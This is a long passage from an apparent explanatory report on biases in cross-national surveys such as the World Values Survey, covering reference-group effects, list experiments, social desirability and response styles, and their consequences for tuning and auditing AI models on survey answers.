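The participants in the second study knew both countries. They were 27 Canadians of European descent who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone completed the questionnaire three times: once in its original wording, once with each statement beginning "Compared to most Japanese", and once with each beginning "Compared to most North Americans". Some statements measured independence, such as enjoying being different from others, and some measured interdependence, such as keeping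 harmony within one's group.

| Comparison in the question | Independence: Canadians | Independence: Japanese | Interdependence: Canadians | Interdependence: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.79 | 2.99 | 3.21 | 2.98 |
| With the other nation | 3.81 | 2.81 | 2.50 | 3.24 |
| With their own nation | 3.43 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 2.62 |

When the questions didn't specify a comparison group, the Canadians scored higher even on interdependence, though that difference could be due to chance. When each group compared itself with the other, both differences were in the direction the experts expected.

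The second row probably overstates the difference between the countries. Canadians who compare themselves with the Japanese report the whole difference, and Japanese students who compare themselves with Canadians report it again in the opposite direction. In the working-hours example, people in A who compared themselves with B would average 5 and people in B who compared themselves with A would average 1. That is a gap of 4, while a common standard gives a gap of 2. Heine and colleagues also acknowledged that their respondents might have been comparing themselves with a stereotype.

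Their third study therefore named no comparison group. They pooled earlier questionnaires from about 1,700 people, mostly students, and compared groups within each country, assuming that people living in the same country measure themselves against similar neighbours.

| Group | Independence | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Canadians of European descent | 3.46 | 3.19 |
| Canadians of Asian descent | 3.23 | 3.34 |
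| Japanese who had spent time in a Western country | 3.34 | 3.11 |
| Japanese who had not | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| All Canadians | 3.37 | 3.29 |
| All Japanese | 3.19 | 3.15 |

Within each country the differences were as expected, but the Canadians again scored higher than the Japanese on both scales. If a developer tuned one assistant on the Canadian answers and another on the Japanese answers, the Canadian one would be slightly more deferential to the group, the opposite of what the experts on Japan described.

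These differences are small, and none accounts for more than 4% of the variation between people. They may also have other explanations. Japanese students who go abroad may already have been more independent before they left. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries*, object that nobody checked which standards the respondents used, and that Canadians of Asian descent may have compared themselves with a stereotype of other Canadians. Some psychologists, including Takano and Osaka, conclude more radically that the questionnaires are accurate and that the view of the Japanese as collectivist is an outdated stereotype. The third study makes that harder to believe, because the expected pattern appeared without any mention of another nation, but it can't establish how much the two countries really differ.

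### Conscientiousness and the accuracy of clocks

Self-ratings are easier to check when they concern something that shows in behaviour. Levine and Norenzayan measured the pace of life in large cities in 31 countries by how fast people walked downtown, how quickly postal clerks handled a simple request and how accurate the public clocks were. Life was fastest in Japan and Western Europe and slowest in poor countries. Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?*, later used indicators such as postal speed, clock accuracy, wealth and life expectancy to test national averages of conscientiousness, the trait of being organised, dutiful and self-disciplined.

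National indicators of conscientiousness, such as postal speed and clock accuracy, correlated strongly with what people believed about each country's national character, but not with how people rated themselves or others they knew. Acquaintances probably apply the same local standard as the people they rate, so their ratings don't solve the problem. *An Attempt to Validate National Mean Scores of Conscientiousness* (Mõttus, Allik and Realo, 2010) found that people in countries with slower post offices and less accurate clocks tended to rate themselves as more conscientious.

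The 2010 paper disputes that such indicators are a fair test. Very few people maintain a country's bank clocks, and they may not resemble the rest of the population. A correlation between places can also be the opposite of the correlation between individuals. In an old American example, immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country, but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants tended to settle where the existing population was better educated. Mõttus and colleagues tried 18 criteria, including health, corruption and democracy, and found that different components of conscientiousness related to them very differently. A single unexpected correlation with clocks is therefore weak evidence that people's standards distort the averages.

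### Measuring the standard with anchoring vignettes

A more direct test measures the standards themselves. In 2004, Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Because everyone reads about the same people, respondents in a country where the average rating is higher are probably applying a more lenient standard. The researcher can then replace each self-rating with its position among that respondent's ratings of the vignettes.

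Suppose a survey asks respondents how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). It also describes three people who want a broken road repaired. The council ignores the first, listens to the second but postpones the work, and repairs the road for the third.

| Rating | Respondent in country A | Respondent in country B |
|---|---|---|
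| Self | 3 | 2 |
| Person whom the council ignores | 3 | 1 |
| Person whom it hears but puts off | 4 | 2 |
| Person who gets the road repaired | 5 | 4 |
| Self, rescaled from 1 to 7 | 2 | 4 |

With three vignettes, a respondent's self-rating can fall in seven positions, from below the person rated lowest (1), through level with that person (2), up to above the person rated highest (7). The respondent in A chose the higher number but feels no more influential than someone the council ignores, while the respondent in B feels as influential as someone who at least gets a hearing.

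King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico to rate their own say in politics. The Chinese respondents gave themselves higher ratings, although Mexico ranked 81 places above China in The Economist's 2010 Democracy Index, as Mõttus and colleagues point out. Rescaling the ratings by the vignettes reversed the order. The new order fits what is known about the two political systems, though the index rates a country's institutions, not how much influence individuals feel they have.

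The correction assumes that people hold themselves to the same standard as the invented characters and that the descriptions mean the same thing in every language. Some respondents also give two characters the same rating or put them in the wrong order, and the method may then yield a range of positions instead of one.

### Evidence that standards differ little

Mõttus and colleagues applied the method to conscientiousness in 2012. They asked 2,965 students in 21 countries to rate themselves on six components of the trait, such as self-discipline and orderliness, and then to rate 30 people described in vignettes. If some countries looked conscientious because their students had a lenient idea of "being on time", those students should also have rated the people in the vignettes leniently.

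Students from different countries largely agreed in how they rated the vignettes. The researchers ranked the vignettes by average rating in each of 22 samples (mainland China supplied two) and compared the rankings. The rank correlations between samples ran from 0.83 to 0.98, with a median of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. A student's country typically accounted for 4% of the variation in ratings of a vignette, compared with 9% for self-ratings. Standards would have to differ between countries more than self-ratings do to reverse a ranking, so the researchers concluded that differences in standards could not have produced the puzzling national order. Correcting for these differences barely changed that order or its correlations with outside measures. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries* (2012), Mõttus and colleagues instead traced part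 of the puzzling order to a habit of choosing the ends of a scale.

This is the strongest evidence against the effect, but it covers only students and one personality trait. Some of the vignettes were also fairly abstract, because specific behaviour can mean different things in different cultures. Abstract descriptions can hide the differences the method is meant to detect. If a vignette describes someone as usually punctual, readers apply their local standard of punctuality, so those in strict and lenient countries may give the same rating.

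*What’s wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* later challenged the effect using value surveys themselves. The paper, whose first version drew on the WVS and a similar programme, compares people's ratings of their own social and economic position with national wealth. Across countries, these ratings rose strongly with wealth, though they should be unrelated to it if respondents compared themselves only with their compatriots. The later version, which covers three datasets, concludes that most people read a label such as "middle class" in the same absolute way everywhere.

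The result rules out an effect strong enough to erase differences in wealth, but a partial effect is still possible. In the second row of the table on working hours, country A still scores higher than B, even though comparison with compatriots has halved the gap. Heine and colleagues did not expect every difference to vanish since, they said, people also judge by introspection. A partial effect does less harm to a ranking of countries than to survey tuning, which trains a model on the percentages themselves.

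### Which WVS items are most vulnerable

Heine and colleagues expected the reference-group effect to be weaker for items about concrete behaviour and for answer options such as "at least twice a day". Their reasoning suggests a rough order of World Values Survey (WVS) items by susceptibility to the effect, but this order is an inference, not a test result.

| Vulnerability | Item | Reason |
|---|---|---|
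| High | Interest in politics, from "very" to "not at all" | A self-description, and "very" has no fixed meaning |
| High | Importance of God in one's life, 1 to 10 | May depend on how devout other people are |
| Medium | Whether an act is justifiable, 1 to 10 | Concerns an act and not the self, but the middle numbers have no labels |
| Medium | Satisfaction with life, 1 to 10 | Comparison may change the feeling itself |
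| Low | Jobs for natives before immigrants | Names a policy, though "strongly agree" is still vague |
| Low | Attendance at religious services | Counts occasions |

The European Social Survey's portraits belong at the top too, because respondents say how much each person is "like" them.

Life satisfaction is a special case because comparison with others is part of what the item measures. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, used Gallup data from 109 countries and found that in 80% of them well-being followed a person's income rank within the country more closely than absolute income. Someone who is less content because the neighbours are richer, and says so, is answering correctly, whereas a person who works 48 hours doesn't work less because the neighbours do the same.

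A yes/no format is probably not enough to prevent the reference-group effect. *How are personality judgments made?* found the same results whether people used a seven-point scale, divided up 990 points or made a two-way choice. "Are you hard-working?" invites comparison with others however many options it has, while the answer to "Did you work last Sunday?" doesn't depend on what the neighbours did.

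Concrete items have a different weakness. People may value most what they lack, an effect Peng, Nisbett and Wong called deprivation. Heine and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues' observation that Singaporean Chinese were more likely than Americans to value choosing their own goals, while Americans were more likely than Chinese to value humility. On the WVS list of qualities for children, parents who think children already obey may leave out obedience and pick independence. A model tuned to these sincere answers might then encourage independence in a country where obedience is so normal that parents don't think to mention it.

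Developers can't just keep the items least vulnerable to this effect. PLURAL leaves out habits such as attendance at religious services, and the views it keeps are often expressed as "very important" or a number out of ten. The language model that turns them into advice has to interpret these answers without knowing the standard the respondent had in mind. WVS Wave 7 contains no anchoring vignettes from which to recover that standard. Adding a few vignettes alongside the most vulnerable items in a later wave would show whether standards for religion or obedience vary more between countries than the students' standards for conscientiousness did.

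## Socially desirable and politically safe answers

Respondents who have understood a question, formed an opinion and settled on a standard may still give a different answer because they think it is approved or safe to say. This is called social desirability bias. A man in Stockholm who thinks homosexuality is wrong may call it justifiable to avoid the awkwardness of looking bigoted. A woman in Beijing who distrusts the government may say she trusts it because she doesn't know who will read her answers and fears for her job or her freedom.

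### Embarrassment and fear

The economist Timur Kuran explained the Soviet Union's rapid decline using preference falsification, his term for publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view. In some accounts of 1989, small protests in Leipzig showed East Germans how many others shared their dislike of the regime. Until then, many could have mistaken their neighbours' caution for support.

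Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that the term "social desirability" is imprecise because it doesn't specify who desires the answer or why the respondent should care. In their theory, a sensitive question distorts an answer only if the respondent has some person or organisation in mind, thinks it could find out the answer, thinks it prefers a particular answer, and expects a cost for giving another. Two WVS topics show how differently these conditions can apply:

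| Condition | Whether homosexuality is justifiable | Confidence in the government |
|---|---|---|
| Who matters | Interviewer, spouse, neighbours | The authorities |
| How they might find out | By listening | By obtaining the records |
| Answer they prefer | Varies by country and household | Confidence |
| Cost of another answer | Usually embarrassment, in some places danger | Under some governments, harassment or prison |

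WVS interviewers promise confidentiality, but this helps only if respondents believe it, and the interviewer still hears every answer. Blair and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which answers depended on the interviewer's race, gender or apparent religiosity. The evidence on religiosity comes from Egypt, where Lisa Blaydes and Rachel Gillum studied how veiled interviewers affected responses. The distribution of answers for Egypt may therefore depend partly on whom the survey team hired. If all the women on a team wear a veil, researchers cannot estimate the effect because they have no unveiled interviewers for comparison.

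Relatives may also be listening, since WVS interviews usually take place at home. William Aquilino studied how a spouse's presence affects answers about marriage, and Blair and colleagues suggest that some people may not answer freely in front of a husband or wife. Blair and colleagues also found that people interviewed for the Afrobarometer, a regional survey, had widely varying beliefs about who sponsored it. Respondents who think the government sent the interviewer have more reason to be careful than those who think a university did.

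### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people admit something without telling the interviewer. The researcher randomly divides the sample into two groups. The control group hears several harmless statements and says how many apply, but not which ones. The treatment group hears the same statements plus a sensitive one. Because chance decided who joined which group, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages, so

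estimated share = mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group

Eric Kramon used the method in Kenya after the 2007 election. The control group heard four statements, such as that politicians had put up posters in the area. One treatment group also heard "You received money from a party or politician". Another heard a statement about having voted for a party or politician because of such money. The table shows the share of each group that gave each number:

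| Statements that applied | Control (622 people) | Received money (653 people) | Voted because of money (569 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 37.8% | 42.9% | 35.9% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 14.7% | 19.9% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 5 | – | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Mean count | 1.730 | 1.934 | 1.965 |

An estimated 20.4% received money (1.934 − 1.730 = 0.204), and an estimated 23.5% voted because of it. The second share can't really be larger than the first, but each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. Direct questions gave a similar figure for receiving money but a clearly lower one for being swayed by it. Kenyans seem to have been willing to say that a politician had paid them but not that the payment had influenced their vote.

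Such large errors are normal for this method. If half the sample hears each list, the variance of the estimate is

variance = [p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C] / (n − 1)

where p is the true share, V is the variance of the count of harmless statements, C is the covariance between that count and the sensitive answer, and n is the sample size. Blair and colleagues take p as 0.5 and use typical values of 0.75 for V and 0.025 for C. With 2,000 respondents, the standard error is then 4.09 points, compared with 1.10 for a direct question that overstates the share by 10 points. The variance is about 14 times as large, so a list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise. In a typical WVS national sample of 1,200, the margin of error would be about 10 points.

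An unbiased method can therefore give a worse estimate than a biased one. According to *Errata*, a list of corrections to the article by Blair and colleagues, a list experiment with 1,000 people is expected to be more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question is biased by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points.

The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they judge the others. It doesn't protect everyone, because a person to whom every statement applies reveals the sensitive answer by giving the highest number. In face-to-face interviews, some respondents count on their fingers in front of the interviewer.

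### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues collected three decades of list experiments and compared 264 of them with direct questions on the same topics. The table includes the corrected figures, and a positive number means more people agreed when asked directly.

| Topic | Experiments | Direct minus list (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian governments | 21 | +14.2 | 7 to 21 |
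| Criticism of authoritarian governments | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8.4 | −13.3 to −3.7 |
| Having voted | 10 | +7 | −1 to 14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 | −2.4 to 9.5 |
| Attitudes to gay people that respondents might hide | 16 | −1.0 | −8 to 6 |
| Attitudes to gay people that respondents might exaggerate | 5 | −1.8 | −19 to 14 |

The biases are typically under 10 points, and Blair and colleagues were surprised to find so little for prejudice. This is the best available reassurance for developers worried about WVS items on homosexuality, but the average could still hide large errors in particular places. People who accept homosexuality have a reason to hide their view in countries where most people condemn it, as do people who condemn it in tolerant countries. These biases run in opposite directions and could average out to nearly zero. Blair and colleagues estimate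 that the true bias on a sensitive question could be anywhere from −22 to +20 points.

### Trust in the government in China and Russia

Surveys in China regularly find that about nine in ten people trust the central government. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in an online survey there and found that direct questions raised reported support for the regime by 16 to 22 points. Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users in 2018 and compared their results with those from a list experiment that Wenfang Tang had placed in the 2012–13 Chinese WVS.

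| Survey and question | Asked directly | List experiment | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS, trust in the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Online survey, trust in the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Online survey, trust in local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| Online survey, support for ending the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |

The last row leaves out people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question. Nicholson and Huang conclude that the Chinese overstate their trust but that most still trust the central government. Their intervals are wide, though. The one for the list estimate of trust in the central government runs from 56% to 97%, so the 13.7-point gap could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap on the term limit, because the direct figure lies above the whole interval for the list estimate. Tang's gap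 may be much smaller because the survey was earlier or because the interviews were face to face. Online respondents were also younger and better educated than the country as a whole.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 to estimate support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions. When they repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, the estimates were 10 to 20 points lower than the polls. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), they warn against taking this gap at face value, because placebo lists, which check whether the method itself lowers the estimates, pointed to what they call artificial deflation. On balance, they think Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested.

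Deflation could also explain part of the Chinese gaps and change how the meta-analysis should be interpreted. If respondents undercount on longer lists, list experiments will overestimate how much people exaggerate their support for a government and underestimate how much they hide prejudice. Across all topics, direct answers were 12 points higher than list estimates where the researchers expected exaggeration, but only 3.5 points lower where they expected concealment. If deflation had lowered every list estimate by 4 points, the true bias would be about 8 points in both cases. This is only an illustration, because the topics differ and 160 of the 166 list experiments that could be checked passed a statistical test for a related problem.

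### Why one correction can't fit every country

Subtracting a fixed amount from every sensitive answer does not reliably correct the bias, because people may overstate a view in one country and understate it in another. Suppose that 70% of people in country A privately accept homosexuality and 78% say so, while in country B 30% accept it and only 20% say so. Subtracting 8 points from both corrects A but lowers B to 12%, even further from the true 30%. The gap between the countries also stays at 58 points, when the private gap is 40.

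Fear also varies between countries. One rough sign of it is that people skip questions about the government more often than harmless ones. In the WVS, this gap has been unusually large among Chinese respondents, but in most of the other authoritarian countries surveyed it is about as small as in democracies. That counts against treating every answer given under an authoritarian government as false. The harshest dictatorships don't allow the WVS, so their citizens are missing from the comparison.

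Survey teams could reduce some of the bias when they collect the answers. Blair and colleagues recommend letting people fill in a secret ballot or listen to questions through headphones, which protects privacy without making the estimates less precise. These methods help respondents who worry about the interviewer or a relative who might overhear, but not those who think the authorities will get the records.

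A model tuned on survey answers may learn what is safe to say about a government as if it were what people value. In the 2018 WVS, 94.6% of Chinese respondents said they trusted the national government. If the list-experiment estimate of 76.7% were right, a model that gave that figure would have a KL loss of about 0.12 on this item, and training would push it towards the survey figure. That does no harm in a model that predicts surveys, but an assistant would carry respondents' caution into private conversations, perhaps with a user asking whether it is wise to file a complaint against an official.

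### Approved answers from simulated respondents

Models also lean towards socially approved answers without any survey tuning. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) gave three models the profiles of 5,441 invented Americans and asked each to answer ten questions from a 2020 American election survey. The models chose approved options, such as more government spending to help people pay for health insurance, more often than the real respondents did. Chapala and colleagues suspect this is largely a side effect of training models not to express stereotypes.

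The researchers then reworded the questions neutrally and in the third person, asking what "this respondent" would think. This brought the answers of two of the three models closer to the human ones. Encouraging the models to be sincere or to reason analytically did not consistently help. With so few items, most of the average improvements can't be generalized to other questions. In a further test using WVS Wave 7 questions and three Western populations outside the United States, the rewording helped on only some items.

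It is also hard to tell whether the models were being agreeable or left-leaning, because left-leaning respondents preferred the approved answer on every question where the researchers could identify one. The human answers are an imperfect benchmark too, since some of the real Americans were presumably also trying to look good. A model that matched them exactly would reproduce that part of the bias.

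### Whether public norms are a proper target

A defender of tuning AI to survey answers could reply that socially desirable answers are the better target because they show how people think they ought to speak. Someone who looks down on a minority but would be ashamed to say so still recognises a norm against saying it. An assistant, like a survey respondent, speaks to strangers, and one trained on views that people admit only when a list experiment hides their individual answers might be ruder than its users would accept from a person.

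The Chinese evidence gives this argument some support. Nicholson and Huang measured self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to make a good impression. People who scored high on it overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that expressing trust is partly a social norm. But fear was probably the main reason people overstated their trust, and self-monitoring made no significant difference to answers about the term limit.

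The argument is much weaker when people can be punished for a wrong answer, since an answer given to avoid prison shows what the government demands. Survey data can't separate fear of punishment from ordinary social pressure, and the two coexist. *Reputational Self-Censorship*, a study of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, examines people who hide their views for fear of sanctions from fellow citizens. Social pressure also affects what people say in democracies. Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, found that Americans expressed less conservative views on race and gender when they knew their answers might be published.

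A public norm can also depend on people misjudging what others think, as it may have in East Germany. If users read in a model's answer that nearly everyone in their country approves of something, those who privately disagree may think they are alone and keep quiet, which makes the next survey look even more unanimous. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) used experiments to study whether believing that an authoritarian leader is popular increases support for him.

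A developer who wants data on public norms would do better to measure them directly. After the item on homosexuality, for example, interviewers could ask what most people in the country would think of someone who called homosexuality justifiable. Comparing the answers would show where private views differ from perceived norms, although people who fear the authorities might answer both questions guardedly.

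## Response styles of agreeing and choosing extremes

Survey respondents have to fit their opinions to a fixed set of options, and some people avoid the ends of the scale whatever the question. Survey researchers call such a habit a response style. People in some countries seem to share response styles, so a model tuned to their answers learns how they use a scale as well as what they think.

### Measuring a response style

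Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas list eight response styles in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, but researchers have mostly studied four. Acquiescence and disacquiescence are the tendencies to agree and disagree with statements regardless of their content. Extreme responding means favouring the ends of a scale, and midpoint responding means favouring the middle.

The usual indices are simple counts. Suppose a person rates n statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and n₅ is the number of times they choose 5. Then

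net acquiescence = (n₅ − n₁) / n

extreme responding = (n₅ + n₁) / n

midpoint responding = n₃ / n

Someone who gives ten statements four 5s, two 4s, three 3s and one 1 scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

These counts can mistake conviction for style. A strict moralist who chooses 1 for all 19 actions on the WVS "justifiable" card has an extreme-responding score of 1, and may have meant every answer. Researchers therefore prefer to count over many unrelated statements, since few people feel strongly about everything. For acquiescence they can also use pairs of statements that contradict each other:

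acquiescence = pairs in which the person agrees with both statements / all pairs

### The same views on a five-point scale

Suppose people in countries A and B hold the same views. Where people in country A choose 2 or 4, half of their counterparts in country B choose the nearest end of the scale instead.

| Country | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
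| B | 20% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 3 | 1.8 |

A researcher who compares only the means will find no difference. The KL divergence between the two distributions, however, is

2 × 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.1) + 2 × 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.2) = 0.14

Training with a KL loss would push a model that gave A's percentages towards B's, so the model would come to represent strong opinions as twice as common in B. Audits have the same problem. On the similarity measure that Durmus and colleagues used, a model that reproduced A's percentages exactly would score 1 for A and 0.78 for B, and an auditor might conclude that the model under-represents B's opinions.

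The mean stays at 3 only because opinion in A is evenly balanced. If A's shares were 5, 10, 20, 40 and 25%, the same habit would change them to 10, 5, 20, 20 and 45% and raise the mean from 3.70 to 3.85. As Mõttus and colleagues explain, extreme responding moves an average further in the direction it already leans. It could make a country that disapproves of homosexuality look even more disapproving.

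Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, raises the average even when opinion is balanced. If a tenth of the people in country A had this habit, agreement would rise from 30% to 37%. The rise would look like support for discrimination if the statement were that men have more right to a job than women, and like support for equality if the statement were reversed.

### How much countries differ

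In *Equivalence in a Cross-National Context*, van Herk (2000) analysed three marketing surveys of more than 6,500 people in six European countries. Greek homemakers chose one end of the scale for 56% of 19 statements about their cooking, compared with 48% in Italy and 38% in France. To separate style from opinion, van Herk selected statements for which the answers from 2 to 4 had about the same average in each country. If people held similar views and used the scale alike, they should also have chosen 5 about equally often, but they didn't.

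| Country | Share of answers that were 5 |
|---|---|
| Greece | 36% |
| Italy | 29% |
| Spain | 24% |
| France | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 17% |
| Germany | 15% |

These statements concerned cooking, laundry and shaving, not morals, and all the Greek respondents were women. Some of the variation probably reflected real opinions. The French, for example, were more positive about butter and margarine as spreads than for making pastry, and about 87% of them spread something on bread, compared with 48% of Italians. But *Response Styles In Rating Scales* (2004), by van Herk and two colleagues, also compared answers with national consumer statistics and with what respondents said they did. Both comparisons showed discrepancies that differences in opinion would not easily explain. Agreement and extreme answers were again more common in the Mediterranean countries than in north-western Europe.

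These response styles are much less consistent in individuals than in national averages. Some people in van Herk's data rated statements on both a five-point and a nine-point scale. The correlation between their two scores averaged 0.29 for extreme responding and was below 0.2 for net acquiescence. A developer therefore can't reliably infer a person's response style from a few answers, even where the national tendency is clear.

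Response styles can also create correlations between opinions. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, studied large representative samples from 11 European Union countries. People who said they cared about their health also tended to give ethnocentric answers, with a correlation of 0.28. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, the correlation fell to 0.02 once the researchers controlled for response styles. People who tend to agree had presumably agreed with both sets of statements. A model trained on individual answers instead of national percentages would learn such correlations.

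Response styles vary more outside Europe. Anne-Wil Harzing compared 26 countries in 2006 and summarises the results in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017). Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the highest use of midpoints of all 26. Respondents in mainland China and Hong Kong also favoured midpoints and avoided the ends of scales, while those in India and Malaysia did nearly the opposite. Malaysians of Chinese descent generally fell between the Malays and the Chinese, so even a correct national average can describe neither of a country's main groups.

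Researchers disagree about which kinds of country produce which style. In *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005) compared about 18,000 questionnaires from employees in 19 countries with Geert Hofstede's national scores for cultural traits such as individualism, though they could measure acquiescence in only 10 of the countries. Both they and Harzing found more acquiescence in collectivist countries. But Harzing found more of it in countries that accept unequal power and dislike uncertainty, while Johnson and colleagues found less. Van Herk and colleagues linked extreme responding to low individualism, while a study of 26 countries linked it to high individualism. Part of the disagreement may come from the small numbers of countries, because countries that differ in one cultural trait usually differ in others. A developer can't safely infer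 a country's response style from its cultural type.

Weighting a sample by age or education will not remove the problem either. Gerhard Meisenberg and Amandy Williams found that less educated people almost everywhere agree more and choose extremes more often, but personal background explained only 1–5% of the differences between individuals. Country characteristics explained 63% of the differences between countries in the tendency to agree and 75% of those in the tendency to choose extremes.

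Survey mode also affects response style. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, people interviewed by telephone agree more and choose more extremes and fewer midpoints than those interviewed in person. Since Pew interviews people in richer countries mostly by telephone, mode may hide some national differences in style and exaggerate others.

### What the corrections destroy

In a balanced scale, half of the statements favour a view and half oppose it. Suppose a neutral person would choose 3 out of 5 but adds *a* points to every answer out of a habit of agreeing. This person answers 3 + *a* to both kinds of statement. The researcher reverses the answers to opposing statements, which turns 3 + *a* into 6 − (3 + *a*) = 3 − *a*. The average of 3 + *a* and 3 − *a* is 3, so the habit cancels out.

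Balancing doesn't remove extreme responding, and writing a true opposite of a statement is often difficult. It also can't distinguish a person who sincerely sees some truth in both statements from one who agrees with anything out of politeness. Balancing corrects the score for the whole scale, but the percentages for each statement remain distorted, and a model trained on national distributions learns those percentages.

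Other researchers centre each answer on the person's own average, and may also divide by the person's standard deviation:

centred answer = answer − mean of all the person's answers

Centring each person's answers on their own mean removes a constant tendency to choose high numbers, but it also removes any real difference in the overall level of the answers. On the WVS card, someone who said that all 19 actions are never justifiable and someone who said that all 19 are always justifiable would both score 0 on every item. Centring therefore erases general permissiveness, which is much of what the items are meant to measure. The centred scores are also no longer on the card's scale, so they can't serve directly as targets for a model.

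Item-response models estimate the style as a separate quantity. In a basic version, the probability that a person chooses an end of the scale is

P(end of scale) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (s − b)))

where s is the person's tendency towards extremes, a is how strongly the item brings out that tendency, and b is how strong the tendency must be before an extreme answer is as likely as not. de Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2008), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research*, applied a more elaborate model to 12,506 consumers in 26 countries, the study that linked extreme responding to individualism. Unlike a simple count, as De Jong and colleagues point out, their model allows some items to reveal the style better than others.

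A model with separate factors for opinion and response style can separate the two in each answer. This assumes that a tendency shared by unrelated items is style. If people in some country really hold firmer convictions about nearly everything, the model will treat this as style and remove it.

Even a perfect division doesn't determine the corrected percentages. In the example of countries A and B, a researcher could adjust B's answers to A's style and obtain 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%, or adjust A's to B's style and obtain 20, 10, 40, 10 and 20%. Either adjustment is enough to compare the countries, but a developer who wants to train a model on a percentage has to choose a style, and no style is neutral.

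The vignettes that Mõttus and colleagues used to test the reference-group effect also help separate response style from real differences in personality. Students in every country rated the same invented people, so the people being rated couldn't explain why students in some countries chose more extreme ratings. Adjusting the students' self-ratings for this habit changed the ranking of countries on conscientiousness. WVS Wave 7 has no vignettes, so developers can't make this adjustment to its data.

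Changing the question can help more than correcting the answers. In a follow-up study, Harzing and her colleagues found that seven-point scales reduced extreme and midpoint responding compared with five-point ones, but had very little effect on agreement and disagreement. Asking respondents to rank the options eliminated all of these differences in response style. The WVS item on qualities for children is close to a ranking, since respondents can choose at most five of eleven. But such an item can't show whether someone cares a great deal about all eleven or about none of them.

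### Error or a way of communicating

Some psychologists regard acquiescence as part of how people communicate. In cultures that value harmony, people may agree with a stranger's statement out of politeness. The psychologist Peter Smith compared countries' levels of acquiescence across several surveys and found correlations between 0.5 and 0.7, even though the surveys had used different questions and samples. This consistency suggests that the differences between countries are not just random noise.

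Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, studied acquiescence, the tendency to agree, in 55 cultural groups from 33 nations. With the usual agree–disagree scales, it was strongest in cultures that favour harmony, similarity to others and openness to their influence, which fits the idea that agreeing is a social habit. But when respondents judged how much they resembled people in short portraits, the format the European Social Survey uses for values, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance and consistency. Acquiescence therefore depends on the question format as well as the culture, so a model can't learn a single national level of it.

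Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers should always estimate response styles, but that whether to subtract them depends on what they are studying. The WVS project doesn't model response styles, and Smith and colleagues observe that it therefore implicitly treats acquiescence as part of the values the survey measures.

Extreme answers can also carry meaning. In another of Harzing's studies, people who had learned more about differences between countries gave more extreme answers on that subject, probably because they were more confident. In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer dismissed response styles as a "myth," but later studies that questioned the same people more than once found that acquiescence was stable over four years and extreme responding over at least one. Stability alone doesn't show whether a style is error, because a real trait such as politeness would also be stable.

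The dispute hardly matters for a model that simulates surveys, which should reproduce the habits either way, but an assistant's responses should depend on whether an answer reflects a habit of speech or an opinion. If Greeks tend to express themselves emphatically, a warmer or more emphatic tone may be justified with Greek users. But a language model that turns survey answers into advice, as in PLURAL, may treat a 5 as a stronger conviction than a 4 and recommend a course of action more firmly, so respondents who only meant to sound agreeable would make the advice more one-sided.

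### Models that say "no"

Language models don't simply copy the human tendency to agree. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models nine classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. The neutral version of a question offered two options, such as whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the clause is valid. Humans tend to say "yes" to such questions, and Braun cites an estimate that the effect is around 10%. When Braun turned the neutral English questions into plain yes/no questions, the models rejected the first option 31% to 203% more often.

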